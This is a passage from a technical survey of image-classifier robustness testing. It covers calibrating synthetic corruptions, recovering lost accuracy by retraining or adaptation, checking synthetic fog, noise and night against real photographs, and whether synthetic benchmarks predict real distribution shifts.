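Most of the loss in accuracy therefore did not come from damage to the data, at least when the task was to tell 16 broad categories apart. The network's accuracy on undistorted photographs fell only slightly, to 99.2%.

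Averages over five levels can hide damage at the top, so the breakdown by level is more useful:

| Level | Mosaic before | Mosaic after | Vertical lines before | Vertical lines after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 96.3% | 79.9% | 95.9% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 93.0% | 70.1% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 35.8% | 88.7% | 50.8% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 14.3% | 69.6% | 36.1% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 47.7% | 19.4% | 90.0% |

At level 5, the two distortions lower the original network's accuracy by 85 and 80 points. After training, it correctly classifies 90% of the line drawings but fewer than half of the mosaics. Calibrating only on the original network would have made the two distortions seem nearly equal in severity.

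The original network's accuracy also doesn't separate mosaic levels 4 and 5. It is between 14% and 15% on both, although the retrained network scores 22 points lower on level 5 than on level 4. Once a reference model is close to guessing, its accuracy can't measure further damage.

Counting the colours left in each picture leads to a similar conclusion. The mosaic tiles are apparently 28 pixels wide at level 5, so a 224-pixel photograph keeps only 64 colours, the averages of an 8 × 8 grid of tiles. The vertical lines transformation at level 5 has 60 columns of segments, each segment 8 pixels high, so it keeps about 1,680 colours. The direction of each line also follows the edges in the photograph.

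The figures for stickers are less reliable. In the benchmark's appendix, the accuracies by level average 45.4% before training and 61.0% after, but the corresponding figures in the main results are 24.6% and 67.4%. For geometric shapes, the "before" figures differ even more, at 12.3% and 64.4%. The mosaic and vertical-line figures match the main results to within about 1.5 points.

It is safer to treat the accuracy after training as a lower bound on what is possible, because a better network or longer training might improve on it. The developers describe it as an upper bound that no normal model can be expected to reach, but on the luminance checkerboard a network without special training reached 98.6%, higher than the retrained ViT-H's 97.8%.

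Retraining can help show whether a calibrated transformation shifts the data or damages it. Suppose lower contrast and an opaque block each reduce a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 80%. The researcher trains one copy of the classifier on low-contrast images and another on images with a block, then tests each on new photographs altered in the same way. If the copies score 89% and 82%, most of the accuracy lost to low contrast was recoverable, while the block probably damaged the data. A third copy should get the same amount of extra training on unaltered images. If its accuracy on unaltered images rises to 92%, some of the apparent recovery comes from longer training.

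This recovery is specific to the transformation used in training. Mu and Gilmer restored full accuracy on any single corruption of their digits by training on it. When they trained on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Training on the test distortions is therefore a useful test of whether images are readable, but a poor measure of how robust a network is to changes it has not been trained on.

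### Cues that people would not use

A retrained network may get the right answer without seeing the object. At the top level of *LAION-C*, geometric shapes cover 93.2% of the object on average, yet the retrained network scores 73.7%. It may be using the background or the few visible fragments of the object. *LAION-C* acknowledges that the network probably relies on features that people would not use, and suggests that some models may recognise heavily covered objects from the background.

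Covering the whole object and retraining would test this. If accuracy stayed near 70%, the network would be relying mostly on the background, and the recovery would be almost no evidence that the object was still recognisable. The distinction matters in use because a boat on a trailer has no water around it to help the network.

The share of the object covered is also a poor measure of damage. At the top level, stickers cover 91.6% of the object, slightly less than the shapes do, but the retrained network scores only 14.3%, far below the score for shapes even allowing for the inconsistent sticker figures. Perhaps a network can learn to ignore plain shapes more easily than pieces of real photographs, which contain misleading textures and objects.

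One sign that a network and a person use different cues is that they fail on different pictures. *LAION-C* measures this with error consistency,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If both are right 60% of the time, p_e is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If they actually agree on 68% of pictures, κ is 0.33. Between people and the networks tested, κ was at most about 0.45, where 1 would mean failing on exactly the same pictures. Those networks had no training on the distortions, so the retrained one could be closer to people or further away.

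Mistakes in preparing the data can also create false cues. If a program processes one class at a time and reuses a single noise pattern within each class, a network can learn to identify the class from the noise instead of the picture. Generating independent noise for every image avoids this.

Whether a label can be recovered from a transformed image also depends on how detailed the labels are. *LAION-C* combines 285 ImageNet classes into 16 categories. A distorted picture may still show a dog after losing every clue to its breed, so a transformation that is harmless for one task can damage the data for another.

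A transformation can be unrealistic even if a retrained network recovers all of its accuracy. *LAION-C* uses distortions designed to be unlike anything in ordinary photographs, yet the retrained network correctly classifies almost all of the vertical-line pictures.

### Recovery without labels

Retraining needs labelled examples of the transformed images. Some methods need only the images. The simplest works on networks with batch normalisation, such as ResNet-50, in which certain layers rescale each feature h as

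h′ = γ(h − μ)/√(v + ε) + β.

The network learned γ and β in training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The mean μ and variance v also come from the training images. If fog lowers the contrast of every test image, the features become weaker and the stored μ and v no longer match their actual mean and variance. Recomputing μ and v from each batch of test images corrects the mismatch without labels or changes to the learned weights.

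Press and colleagues tested this on their streams of changing corruptions, using batches of 64 images. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 17.3% to 27.9% on CCC-Medium, from 34.1% to 42.6% on CCC-Easy, and from 1.5% to 6.8% on CCC-Hard. The improvement shows that part of the original loss came from a mismatch inside the network. The accuracy that is still missing could be damage or could be the network's own failure, and results from other methods on CCC-Medium suggest that much of it is the latter:

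| Network | Adaptation | Accuracy on CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Tent | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 17.3% |
| ResNet-50 | New mean and variance | 27.9% |
| ResNet-50 | RDumb | 38.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 42.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 with AugMix and DeepAugment | EATA | 58.5% |

All six results come from the same streams. A researcher who tried only Tent might conclude that the images were unreadable, although another network classifies well over half of them correctly. Only the highest accuracy is useful for setting an upper limit on the damage.

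The length of the test also matters. On four corruptions that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, the adaptation method ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images and then slowly declined. Accuracy near that peak is therefore a better measure of whether information remains in the images than the average over a long run, which includes the method's later decline.

Lin and colleagues leave the classifier alone and correct the images. Their system chooses a sequence of standard corrections, such as noise reduction and contrast adjustment, that brings a set of images statistically closer to a clean set. It uses no labels for the new images, and it can't add information about what a particular photograph originally showed. If accuracy rises, the image must therefore have contained the necessary information all along. These are their results for an ordinary ResNet-50, averaged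 over the five levels:

| Corruption | Before correction | After correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 28.6% | 42.8% | 14.2 points |
| Gaussian noise | 31.1% | 43.4% | 12.3 points |
| Contrast | 35.6% | 37.7% | 2.1 points |
| Brightness | 65.2% | 65.7% | 0.6 points |
| Snow | 30.5% | 29.3% | −1.1 points |

Lin and colleagues note that a corruption may have no inverse, which could explain why some losses remain. But the gains don't match how reversible the corruptions are. The gain is far larger for random noise, which has no exact inverse, than for reduced contrast, which is reversible apart from rounding. The system is probably better at removing noise. When Lin and colleagues combined Gaussian noise with reduced contrast, the gain was exactly zero for all six versions of ResNet-50 they tested, presumably because the system made no correction.

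A detector can also fail because its alarm threshold no longer fits. Efe and Temizel measured their inspection systems with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty product gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%. They tested the systems on a random mixture of unaltered, darkened and shrunken images, and also on each altered condition separately:

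| System | Clean images | Altered conditions, scored separately | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% |
| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.5% |

SALAD does much better when each condition is evaluated separately. Darkening raises its scores for normal and faulty products alike, so a normal product in a dark picture can score higher than a faulty one in a bright picture. A separate threshold for each condition would recover most of the lost performance. It would help CSAD much less, because CSAD is also worse at telling normal from faulty products within a single condition.

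Even CSAD's loss can't come mainly from damage to the images, since Efe and Temizel's classifier does almost as well on the altered images as on the clean ones. The version in the table was trained without darkened or shrunken images. This is stronger evidence than recovery by retraining, because it also shows that a system can cope with such changes without training on them.

### When a calibrated strength causes damage

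Damage makes it harder to compare training methods. In the opening example, a perfect classifier would score only 8.75 points more than the reference model on the set with blanks, so good methods have little room to stand out. The researcher can lower the target drop, keep overlays away from the object, or remove unreadable images from the comparison. People or a fixed rule, such as a limit on the share of the object covered, should decide which images to remove, because a model's choices would favour models that resemble it.

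Damaged images can be appropriate for testing a monitoring system. A camera with mud on its lens may send pictures that nobody can read, and a good system should flag them. The researcher should report such a test as a simulated camera failure, because it provides little evidence about how the model handles readable pictures in unfamiliar conditions.

Some real shifts destroy information too. At dusk, a camera collects fewer photons, and some objects become too dark to recognize. A synthetic version that left every object recognizable would be too easy. The transformation should remove as much information as real dusk does, and measuring that amount requires photographs taken at dusk.

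## Do the transformed images resemble images from a real shift?

A researcher who has measurements or photographs of real dusk can check a synthetic version against them. Light measurements can set the strength of the transformation without reference to any model. The researcher can then compare the transformed images with the photographs to see how closely they match. The strength that fits the measurements may differ from the strength that produces the target drop in performance. If so, the shift calibrated to that drop is milder or harsher than real dusk.

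### Sensor noise measured on a camera

Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, measured the noise of four cameras, two in an iPhone 11 Pro and two made by Sony. They assumed that the variance of the noise rises in a straight line with brightness:

variance = aμ + b.

Here μ is the average pixel value, a sets the photon noise and b is the noise from the electronics. At each ISO (the camera's sensitivity setting), they took pairs of photos of an evenly lit blank board at many exposure times. Subtracting one photo in a pair from the other cancels everything except the noise. They discarded nearly black and nearly white frames, removed outliers and fitted the line. For the iPhone's main camera at ISO 3200, the line explained 99.95% of the variation in the red channel.

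Suppose a camera at dusk has a = 0.002 and b = 0.0001 (invented values). A pixel with value 0.4 then has a noise variance of 0.0009, or a standard deviation of 0.03. The worked calibration reached the target drop with a noise standard deviation of 0.133, over four times what this camera would produce at dusk.

A noise model can closely fit pictures of a blank board and still be wrong for real scenes. When ISO rises, a should rise too, because fewer photons produce the same pixel value. But a levelled off at high ISO in both the iPhone's own noise profile and Bhatt and Kaiser's first fit. The phone turned out to smooth uniform areas even in its raw files, so the blank board looked less noisy than a real scene. Bhatt and Kaiser corrected the model with pictures of textured scenes, then ran the same denoising program on real and synthetic noisy pictures and compared the resulting PSNR. The gap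 between real and synthetic was 54 to 64% smaller with the corrected model than with the manufacturers' profiles, but roughly two-fifths of it remained unexplained.

The straight-line model gets less accurate as the light fades. *Towards General Low-Light Raw Noise Synthesis and Modeling* (2023) describes it as far from the real noise distribution in low light. *Dancing under the stars* (2022) compared noise models for video shot by starlight, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. A physical model fitted to the camera scored 0.069, and an off-the-shelf learned model scored 0.513.

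Brightness should also be fitted to real photographs. Most cameras respond to fading light with a longer exposure or a higher ISO, so a dusk photograph may be nearly as bright as a noon one but noisier and more blurred. Darkening the pixels by the measured loss of daylight would then make the image too dark. It is safer to measure real dusk photographs from the same camera and keep the altered ones within their range. For rain and snow, Hasan and Peng set the limits at the 10th and 90th percentiles of real photographs, using two statistics for each kind of weather. They point out that this checks only the chosen statistics and doesn't show that models will rank the same way in real weather.

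### Fog measured by visibility

Fog has a convenient field measurement, since weather stations report visibility in metres. The standard optical model for a pixel at distance d is

x′ = tx + (1 − t)A, with t = exp(−βd),

where t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, A is the brightness of the fog and β is its density. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which t falls to 0.05, so β is about 3/V. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) used this model to make five foggy versions of a set of street scenes, each with a constant visibility. *SynFog* (2024) uses densities of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, which correspond to 600, 300 and 150 metres.

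In fog with a visibility of 150 metres and a brightness of 0.75, a dark car with a pixel value of 0.1 appears as 0.31 at 20 metres, 0.51 at 50 metres and 0.72 at 150 metres. ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, and at its mildest level the overlay has a weight of at least 0.60 everywhere. For a dog two metres from the camera, real fog would have that weight only at β = 0.46, a visibility of under 7 metres. Almost nobody photographs dogs in fog that thick, so even level 1 is a poor imitation of real fog for close objects.

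The brightness A can come from field data too. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, analysed over 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog from two collections. The fog's red, green and blue values were nearly equal, as the physics of large droplets predicts, so they made their synthetic fog grey. They also kept its brightness between 0.6374 and 0.8555. These limits are the average brightness of each collection, so some of the real fog must lie outside them.

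In 440 pairwise comparisons, people preferred this fog to that of an older method 93% of the time. The comparisons do not show how people would judge the new fog next to a photograph of real fog.

### Adding scene geometry

Fog is one of many effects that depend on distance. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) presents 20 corruptions, most of which use the three-dimensional layout of the scene. Near objects blur more than far ones when the camera moves, and defocus leaves part of the scene sharp, whereas ImageNet-C blurs the whole picture equally. Added lamps cast shadows, and changing the viewpoint hides some objects behind others.

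Kar and colleagues' corruptions have more realistic geometry than those in ImageNet-C, but their severity isn't based on field measurements. For corruptions with a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they matched the counterpart's average SSIM at each of the five severity levels. They kept the other corruptions in a similar range.

They compared their defocus with pictures made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for realistic visual effects, because labelled photographs of the real effects were scarce. They applied both to 200 images and measured the errors of a network that estimates which way each surface faces. The errors under the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. Some correlation would be expected anyway, because some images are hard under any corruption, but ImageNet-C's defocus blur and shot noise gave clearly weaker correlations. This is good evidence that an imitation that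 takes little effort to produce can replace one that takes much more, but the comparison doesn't test whether either matches a real lens.

Most photographs come without depth measurements, but Kar and colleagues show that estimated depth can be used instead. Errors on images made with estimated depth correlated with errors on images made with true depth at 0.90 for near focus, 0.78 for fog and 0.69 for far focus.

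### Distances between sets of images

A researcher who has real dusk photographs can pass them and the transformed images through a trained network and compare the features. The simplest comparison is the mean discrepancy, the distance between the average features of the two sets. The Fréchet distance, defined earlier in connection with LAION, also compares the spread of the features.

Suppose the feature is darkness, and real dusk photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. If every transformed photograph has a darkness of exactly 5, the mean discrepancy is 0, but the Fréchet distance is 2² = 4 because the spreads differ. Calibrated transformations could realistically have this problem, because they apply a single strength to every photograph, while real dusk varies from minute to minute.

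The distance between transformed and real images is hard to interpret without other distances to compare it with. The distance between two halves of the real dusk collection is the smallest one could hope for, and the distance from unaltered noon photographs to the dusk collection is the starting point before any transformation. Differences in content also increase these distances, for example when one collection shows streets and the other shows dogs. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) avoids that problem for noise by subtracting the clean picture from the noisy one and comparing only what remains, which requires a clean and a noisy photograph of the same scene.

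Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, compared two kinds of check. They turned 40 clear-day driving photographs into fog, rain, snow and night, using two rule-based libraries (imgaug and albumentations) and four generative image editors. One check measured the distance from real photographs of the condition in the features of CLIP, relative to the distance from bad-weather and night photographs in general. For the other, three vision-language models judged whether each picture was convincing. Some of the results were:

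| Method | Accepted as fog | Accepted as night | Average feature distance, four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| albumentations | 64.2% | 12.5% | 299.6 |
| imgaug | 61.7% | 15.8% | 201.5 |
| Flux Kontext | 73.9% | 17.6% | 99.9 |
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 97.5% | 95.8% | 53.7 |
| Real photographs | 99.2% | 100% | 0.2 to 3.2, depending on condition |

Simple rules imitate fog tolerably but night badly, because lowering the brightness doesn't switch on headlights and street lamps. The best generative editors add these lights, but they sometimes change the scene as well. Altered content was the only reason for two-thirds of the judges' rejections of Qwen's pictures, and it could make the original label wrong. Looking unreal was the only reason for nearly all their rejections of imgaug's pictures.

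The acceptance rates for real and edited pictures are not quite comparable, because the judges saw the real photographs alone but saw each edited picture beside its original and could reject it for changed content. Ruck and colleagues also suspect that editors may score well by exaggerating, since light rain in a real photograph can be hard to notice.

The results of the two checks differ most for night. Every method's night pictures, even those the judges nearly always accepted, were 65 to 110 times as far from real night photographs as other real night photographs were. Ruck and colleagues think that the features mostly reflect overall colour and brightness, which obscures whether the lighting makes sense.

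### The average change that a transformation causes

Mintun and colleagues had a similar difficulty with brightness. They needed distances between transformations, so they represented each transformation t by the average change it causes in a network's features F:

f(t) = average over images x of [F(t(x)) − F(x)].

Because the same images appear before and after the transformation, their content largely cancels out. If F had two features and noise changed them by (3, 0) on one image and (5, 2) on another, the noise's representation would be the average change, (4, 1).

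They trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations and tested them on the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. For each combination, they measured the distance from each corruption to the nearest altered sample, which they called the minimal sample distance. Networks generally made fewer errors when this distance was smaller, and the rank correlation between the two exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

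Brightness was one of the exceptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their features may represent it poorly because it is a single simple property that varies a lot between images. Averaging could make this worse, because brightening affects dark and pale photographs differently and the changes may partly cancel. Feature distances may therefore be unreliable for imitating dusk, so it is safer to also compare brightness and contrast directly.

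They used the nearest sample because the mean discrepancy predicted error poorly. In one experiment, they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested on impulse noise. As the share of training images with impulse noise shrank, the mean discrepancy grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. A few close matches were enough for training, but a test set needs more than a few because its average accuracy depends on all of its images.

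### A classifier that separates real from transformed

A more demanding check is to train a second classifier to tell darkened noon photographs from real dusk photographs, and then test it on new ones. With equal numbers of each, the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach is

½(1 + TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images. If TV is 0, nothing beats guessing. If it is 0.2, the best classifier gets 60% right, and a perfect one requires two distributions that do not overlap at all.

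An accuracy near 50% suggests that the transformed images resemble the real ones, if the classifier is strong and has plenty of examples. With only 200 test images, a measured accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of 57%.

Near-perfect accuracy is common and harder to interpret. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) recreated 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears by describing each one in words and giving the description to image generators. A classifier separated the real pictures from the generated ones with very high confidence, although people find this difficult. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that the traces generators leave in their pictures are hard to remove. A classifier that identifies which of four generators made a picture was still 98% accurate when the pictures were blended with noise at a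 weight of 0.8.

Simple transformations also leave traces. Multiplying every pixel value by 0.4 leaves none above 102 out of 255, so a single street lamp brighter than that can show that a photograph is real, even though the lamp hardly matters for recognising a dog. Image size, file compression and the make of the camera can also distinguish real images from transformed ones.

The researcher can resize and save the real and transformed images in the same way, and can train the same kind of classifier to separate two real dusk collections. If that classifier reaches 99% accuracy, then 99% accuracy at separating real from transformed images is not evidence of a bad imitation. The researcher can also remove a suspected trace and check whether the reference model's predictions change. A trace that people can hardly see may still affect a model's predictions, as the JPEG compression of ImageNet-C's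 files did.

When generated and real pictures are perfectly separable, good results on one set don't guarantee good results on the other. The study of cats and bears demonstrates this with a classifier trained on correct labels for generated pictures and wrong labels for real ones, a flaw that testing on generated pictures alone would never reveal. But nothing in ordinary training encourages such a model, so separability alone is weak evidence that an imitation is useless.

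### How CNS-Bench makes graded shifts

Most generative editing turns a condition on or off. With CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues tried to vary the condition on a continuous scale. They used Stable Diffusion 2.0, a text-guided model that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps.

1. They first brought the generator closer to ImageNet by learning a new "word" for each class from ImageNet photographs. This lowered the Fréchet distance to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the generated pictures from 68% to 74%.
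2. For each of 100 classes and 14 shifts, they trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, that pushes the picture towards a condition such as heavy snow. If θ is the original set of weights and Δ the extra set, the generator uses θ + sΔ, and s is the strength parameter.
3. They generated pictures from the same random start at six values of s, from 0 to 2.5. The adapter stayed off for the first quarter of the steps, when the layout forms, so that the object would keep roughly its shape.
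4. They filtered out pictures that no longer showed their class.

The last step matters because a strong adapter can replace the object. In a sample of snow and cartoon-style pictures that people helped to label, only 2,110 of 2,966 still clearly belonged to their class at s = 2.5. The automatic filter compares each picture with text descriptions of its class and with its own unshifted version, and rejects it if two of four measures look wrong. On the labelled pictures, it correctly rejected 88% of those that no longer belonged to their class and wrongly rejected 12% of the others. A simpler filter based only on CLIP's text matching correctly rejected 90% but wrongly rejected 36%, and many of the pictures it wrongly rejected were just hard to classify.

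The published set contains 192,168 of the 420,000 generated pictures. People checked 300 pictures and found that 3 did not show their class. Dünkel and colleagues tested models only on random seeds that passed the filter at every scale, which probably makes the set somewhat easier than the generator's usual output.

The strength parameter s controls the shift less consistently than the formula implies. Raising s by 0.5 increased the measured presence of the shift in 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of pictures at s = 1 and 84% at s = 2.5.

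Dünkel and colleagues compared the generated weather with real weather using OOD-CV, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object. A ResNet-50 trained on that collection's ordinary photographs scored about 95% on generated weather up to s = 1.5, and its accuracy began to decline at s = 2. On 500 real weather photographs it scored 68.4%, lower than on generated weather at any strength. They attribute the gap to other problems in the real photographs, such as low quality, noise and partly hidden objects. The generated weather may also be too mild, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations. The evidence for fog is very limited because the collection has only 24 foggy photographs, and the accuracy on them has a standard error of about 10 points.

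They also show the generated pictures closest to some of the real ones, and these look convincing. But the closest five out of thousands will usually look better than a typical generated picture.

### Does training on the imitation help with the real shift?

If transformed images are difficult for the same reasons as images from a real shift, training on them should improve accuracy on the real images. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of their transformed images and ordinary ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose from 27.34% to 37.57% on ImageNet-R, which contains real paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, but fell from 80.15% to 78.11% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

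A gain of ten points is substantial and harder to dismiss than a visual resemblance. But it mainly supports the style shifts, because eight of the 14 shifts were modelled on ImageNet-R and the test contains no weather. Without a network trained further on unshifted generated pictures, the experiment also can't show how much of the gain comes from the shifts themselves. Many of the pictures could still be poor imitations, because a small share of close matches can be enough to improve training, as the mixture of noise and blur showed.

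Synthetic images can also fail to improve a model for reasons other than poor realism. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on synthetic fog and then on 1,140 photographs of real fog, split into training, validation and test sets. With the default learning rate, the synthetic stage made the detectors worse on real fog than training on real fog alone. With a rate ten times higher, it improved average precision by up to 1.17 points. The synthetic images were the same in both cases, so the first result alone would not have shown that they were unrealistic.

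A small feature distance does not guarantee that the images are useful, either. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) found that generated scans selected for looking typical in a network's feature space did not necessarily help a classifier.

### Similar pictures, different failures

Researchers want the model to fail on the transformed images as it would on real ones, and resemblance is only a proxy for that. Images can look alike and still produce different failures. Friedman and Chowers used a generator that turns lists of random numbers into small images. They trained classifiers on images from one region of those numbers and tested them on images from another. The two sets look much the same to a person, but accuracy fell sharply. It fell by around 10% even for classifiers trained with heavily varied images.

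Images that look different can also produce similar failures. Hasan and Peng compared their corruptions by the pattern of errors each caused across crowd-counting models and datasets. Lens flare is a bright glow from a lamp or the sun, and haze is a grey veil that thickens with distance, yet their error patterns had a rank correlation of 0.944. Some of that agreement arises because almost any corruption raises relative error more on certain datasets. But none of the other 252 pairs had a correlation above 0.90, and the typical correlation between corruptions of different families was about 0.51.

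Hasan and Peng kept both corruptions because haze is in the scene, while flare arises inside the lens. Either would probably work for ranking counting models, but someone deciding whether to buy a better lens needs to know which one is causing the errors.

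## Do results under synthetic transformations predict results under real shifts?

The most direct test of a transformation is to run many models on both the transformed images and real shifted images. If the models that do well on darkened noon photographs also do well on real dusk photographs, the darkened set is useful for choosing a model, even if it doesn't look like dusk. Researchers usually report the result as a correlation across models. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

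Published correlations between results under synthetic transformations and results under real shifts range from slightly below zero to 0.92. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy on ordinary photographs and others did not.

### Better models tend to score higher on everything

Suppose four classifiers have clean accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 90%. Each loses 20 points when a researcher adds noise to the images, and 10 points on photos taken at dusk. Their noisy and dusk accuracies then have a correlation of exactly 1, but the noise test wasn't needed to predict the dusk accuracies, because clean accuracy predicts them just as well.

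Taori, Dave and colleagues proposed a way to remove this effect in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on clean ones for 78 standard models, which had ordinary ImageNet training and no special robustness method. A curve β fitted to these points gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a model is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

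ρ = A_shifted − β(A_clean).

The curve becomes a straight line when both accuracies are converted to log-odds, log[A/(1 − A)]. On this scale, an increase from 98% to 99% is larger than an increase from 50% to 51%.

For example, suppose a shift lowers classifier A's accuracy from 80% to 75% and classifier B's from 90% to 76%. If standard models with the same clean accuracies usually score 68% and 80% after the shift, A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −4, although B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images.

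A training method can raise effective robustness (ρ) just by making a model less accurate on clean images, since β then predicts a lower shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when the method is applied to the same model. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to fool the network, shows why both measures are necessary. On one test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

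### The dispute over ImageNet classifiers

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 types of corruption, and the real shifts included ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Among the models with extra training data or a robustness method, effective robustness to corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Other real shifts gave similar results, and they concluded that robustness to synthetic shifts often transferred little or not at all to real ones.

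Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several real shifts, and it did so inconsistently. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

However, transfer is hard to find on ImageNetV2. The standard models lie almost perfectly on the fitted line, and the most robust of the accurate models are only about 2 points above it. With so little variation to predict, sampling error alone would weaken any correlation. The images in ImageNetV2 are also just ordinary photographs, and it isn't obvious why a network that is robust to noise or fog should do better on them.

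The paper's conclusion was about averages over many corruptions, so some single corruptions could still predict real shifts better. Brightness and Gaussian blur did correlate more strongly with shifts between datasets, but models trained on brightened or blurred images gained no substantial effective robustness on those shifts. A corruption can therefore help predict robustness even if training on it doesn't substantially improve robustness.

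An early version of these results had circulated since late 2019. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), challenged them with new sets of real images. One set contains 1,000 blurry photographs, which they found by searching the photo site Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. They also collected ImageNet-R, the 30,000 artistic renditions on which Dünkel and colleagues later tested their retrained network. For shop fronts, they trained on Google Street View images from North America and tested on France. These are some of the error rates for ResNet-50:

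| Training | Clean, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Shop fronts, North America | Shop fronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | not reported | not reported |

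DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error on ImageNet-R by almost 11 points but leaves the clean error nearly unchanged, so a general gain in accuracy cannot explain the improvement. Taori and colleagues confirmed this with their own measure, effective robustness, which was 11.2 points for the same combination.

None of the methods helps much in France, where the error roughly doubles. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French buildings and shop fronts look different, and training on altered textures does little to prepare a network for this. Their methods also failed on a collection of clothing photographs in which the size, viewpoint or visibility of the garments changed. Accuracy there rose only about as much as it did on unshifted photographs. Erasing rectangles from the training pictures, which imitates occlusion, raised the score on heavily hidden clothes from 41.2 to 42.6, but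 style transfer, which repaints the whole picture without covering anything, raised it to 43.2.

The results on blur and ImageNet-R are weaker evidence for synthetic benchmarks than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest when they call them a "resounding validation". Four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are types of blur, so real blur is among the easiest shifts for it to predict. The same methods help on both synthetic and real shifts, but that doesn't show that they help by similar amounts. Some of the methods, such as using a larger network, also improve accuracy on clean images.

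Although their conclusions differ, both groups found large gains on ImageNet-R, and neither found a method that helped with every real shift. They disagree mainly about which real shifts a synthetic benchmark should predict.

Mintun and colleagues suggested that results carry over when the synthetic and real images are perceptually similar, and probably don't when they are dissimilar. This would explain the success with blur and the failure in France. ImageNet-R fits less well, because no corruption in ImageNet-C makes a photo of a dog look like embroidery, although DeepAugment changes textures drastically and may produce images that are similar enough.

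They measured feature distances only between synthetic alterations and synthetic corruptions, so they did not test the idea on real shifts. A proper test would measure the distance between each synthetic set and each real set before comparing results, then check whether closer pairs have higher correlations. Otherwise, researchers may be tempted to call two sets similar only after finding that results carry over between them.

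### Choosing corruptions by how much they overlap

If no single corruption predicts real shifts well, a better mixture of corruptions might. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for such a mixture in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* by measuring how much 40 candidate corruptions overlap. Two corruptions overlap if training on either makes a network more robust to the other.

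For corruptions 1 and 2, they train one network on clean images, one on images with corruption 1 and one on images with corruption 2. Let R be a network's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlap score is the average of two fractions, or 0 if that average is negative:

- the improvement in R on corruption 2 from training on corruption 1, divided by the improvement from training on corruption 2 itself
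- the improvement in R on corruption 1 from training on corruption 2, divided by the improvement from training on corruption 1 itself.

Suppose a network trained on clean images keeps 40% of its accuracy under noise and 50% under blur. Training on noise raises these to 90% and 60%, and training on blur raises them to 55% and 90%. On blur, noise training gives (60 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.25 of the benefit of blur training. On noise, blur training gives (55 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.30 of the benefit of noise training. The overlap is the mean of the two fractions, 0.275.

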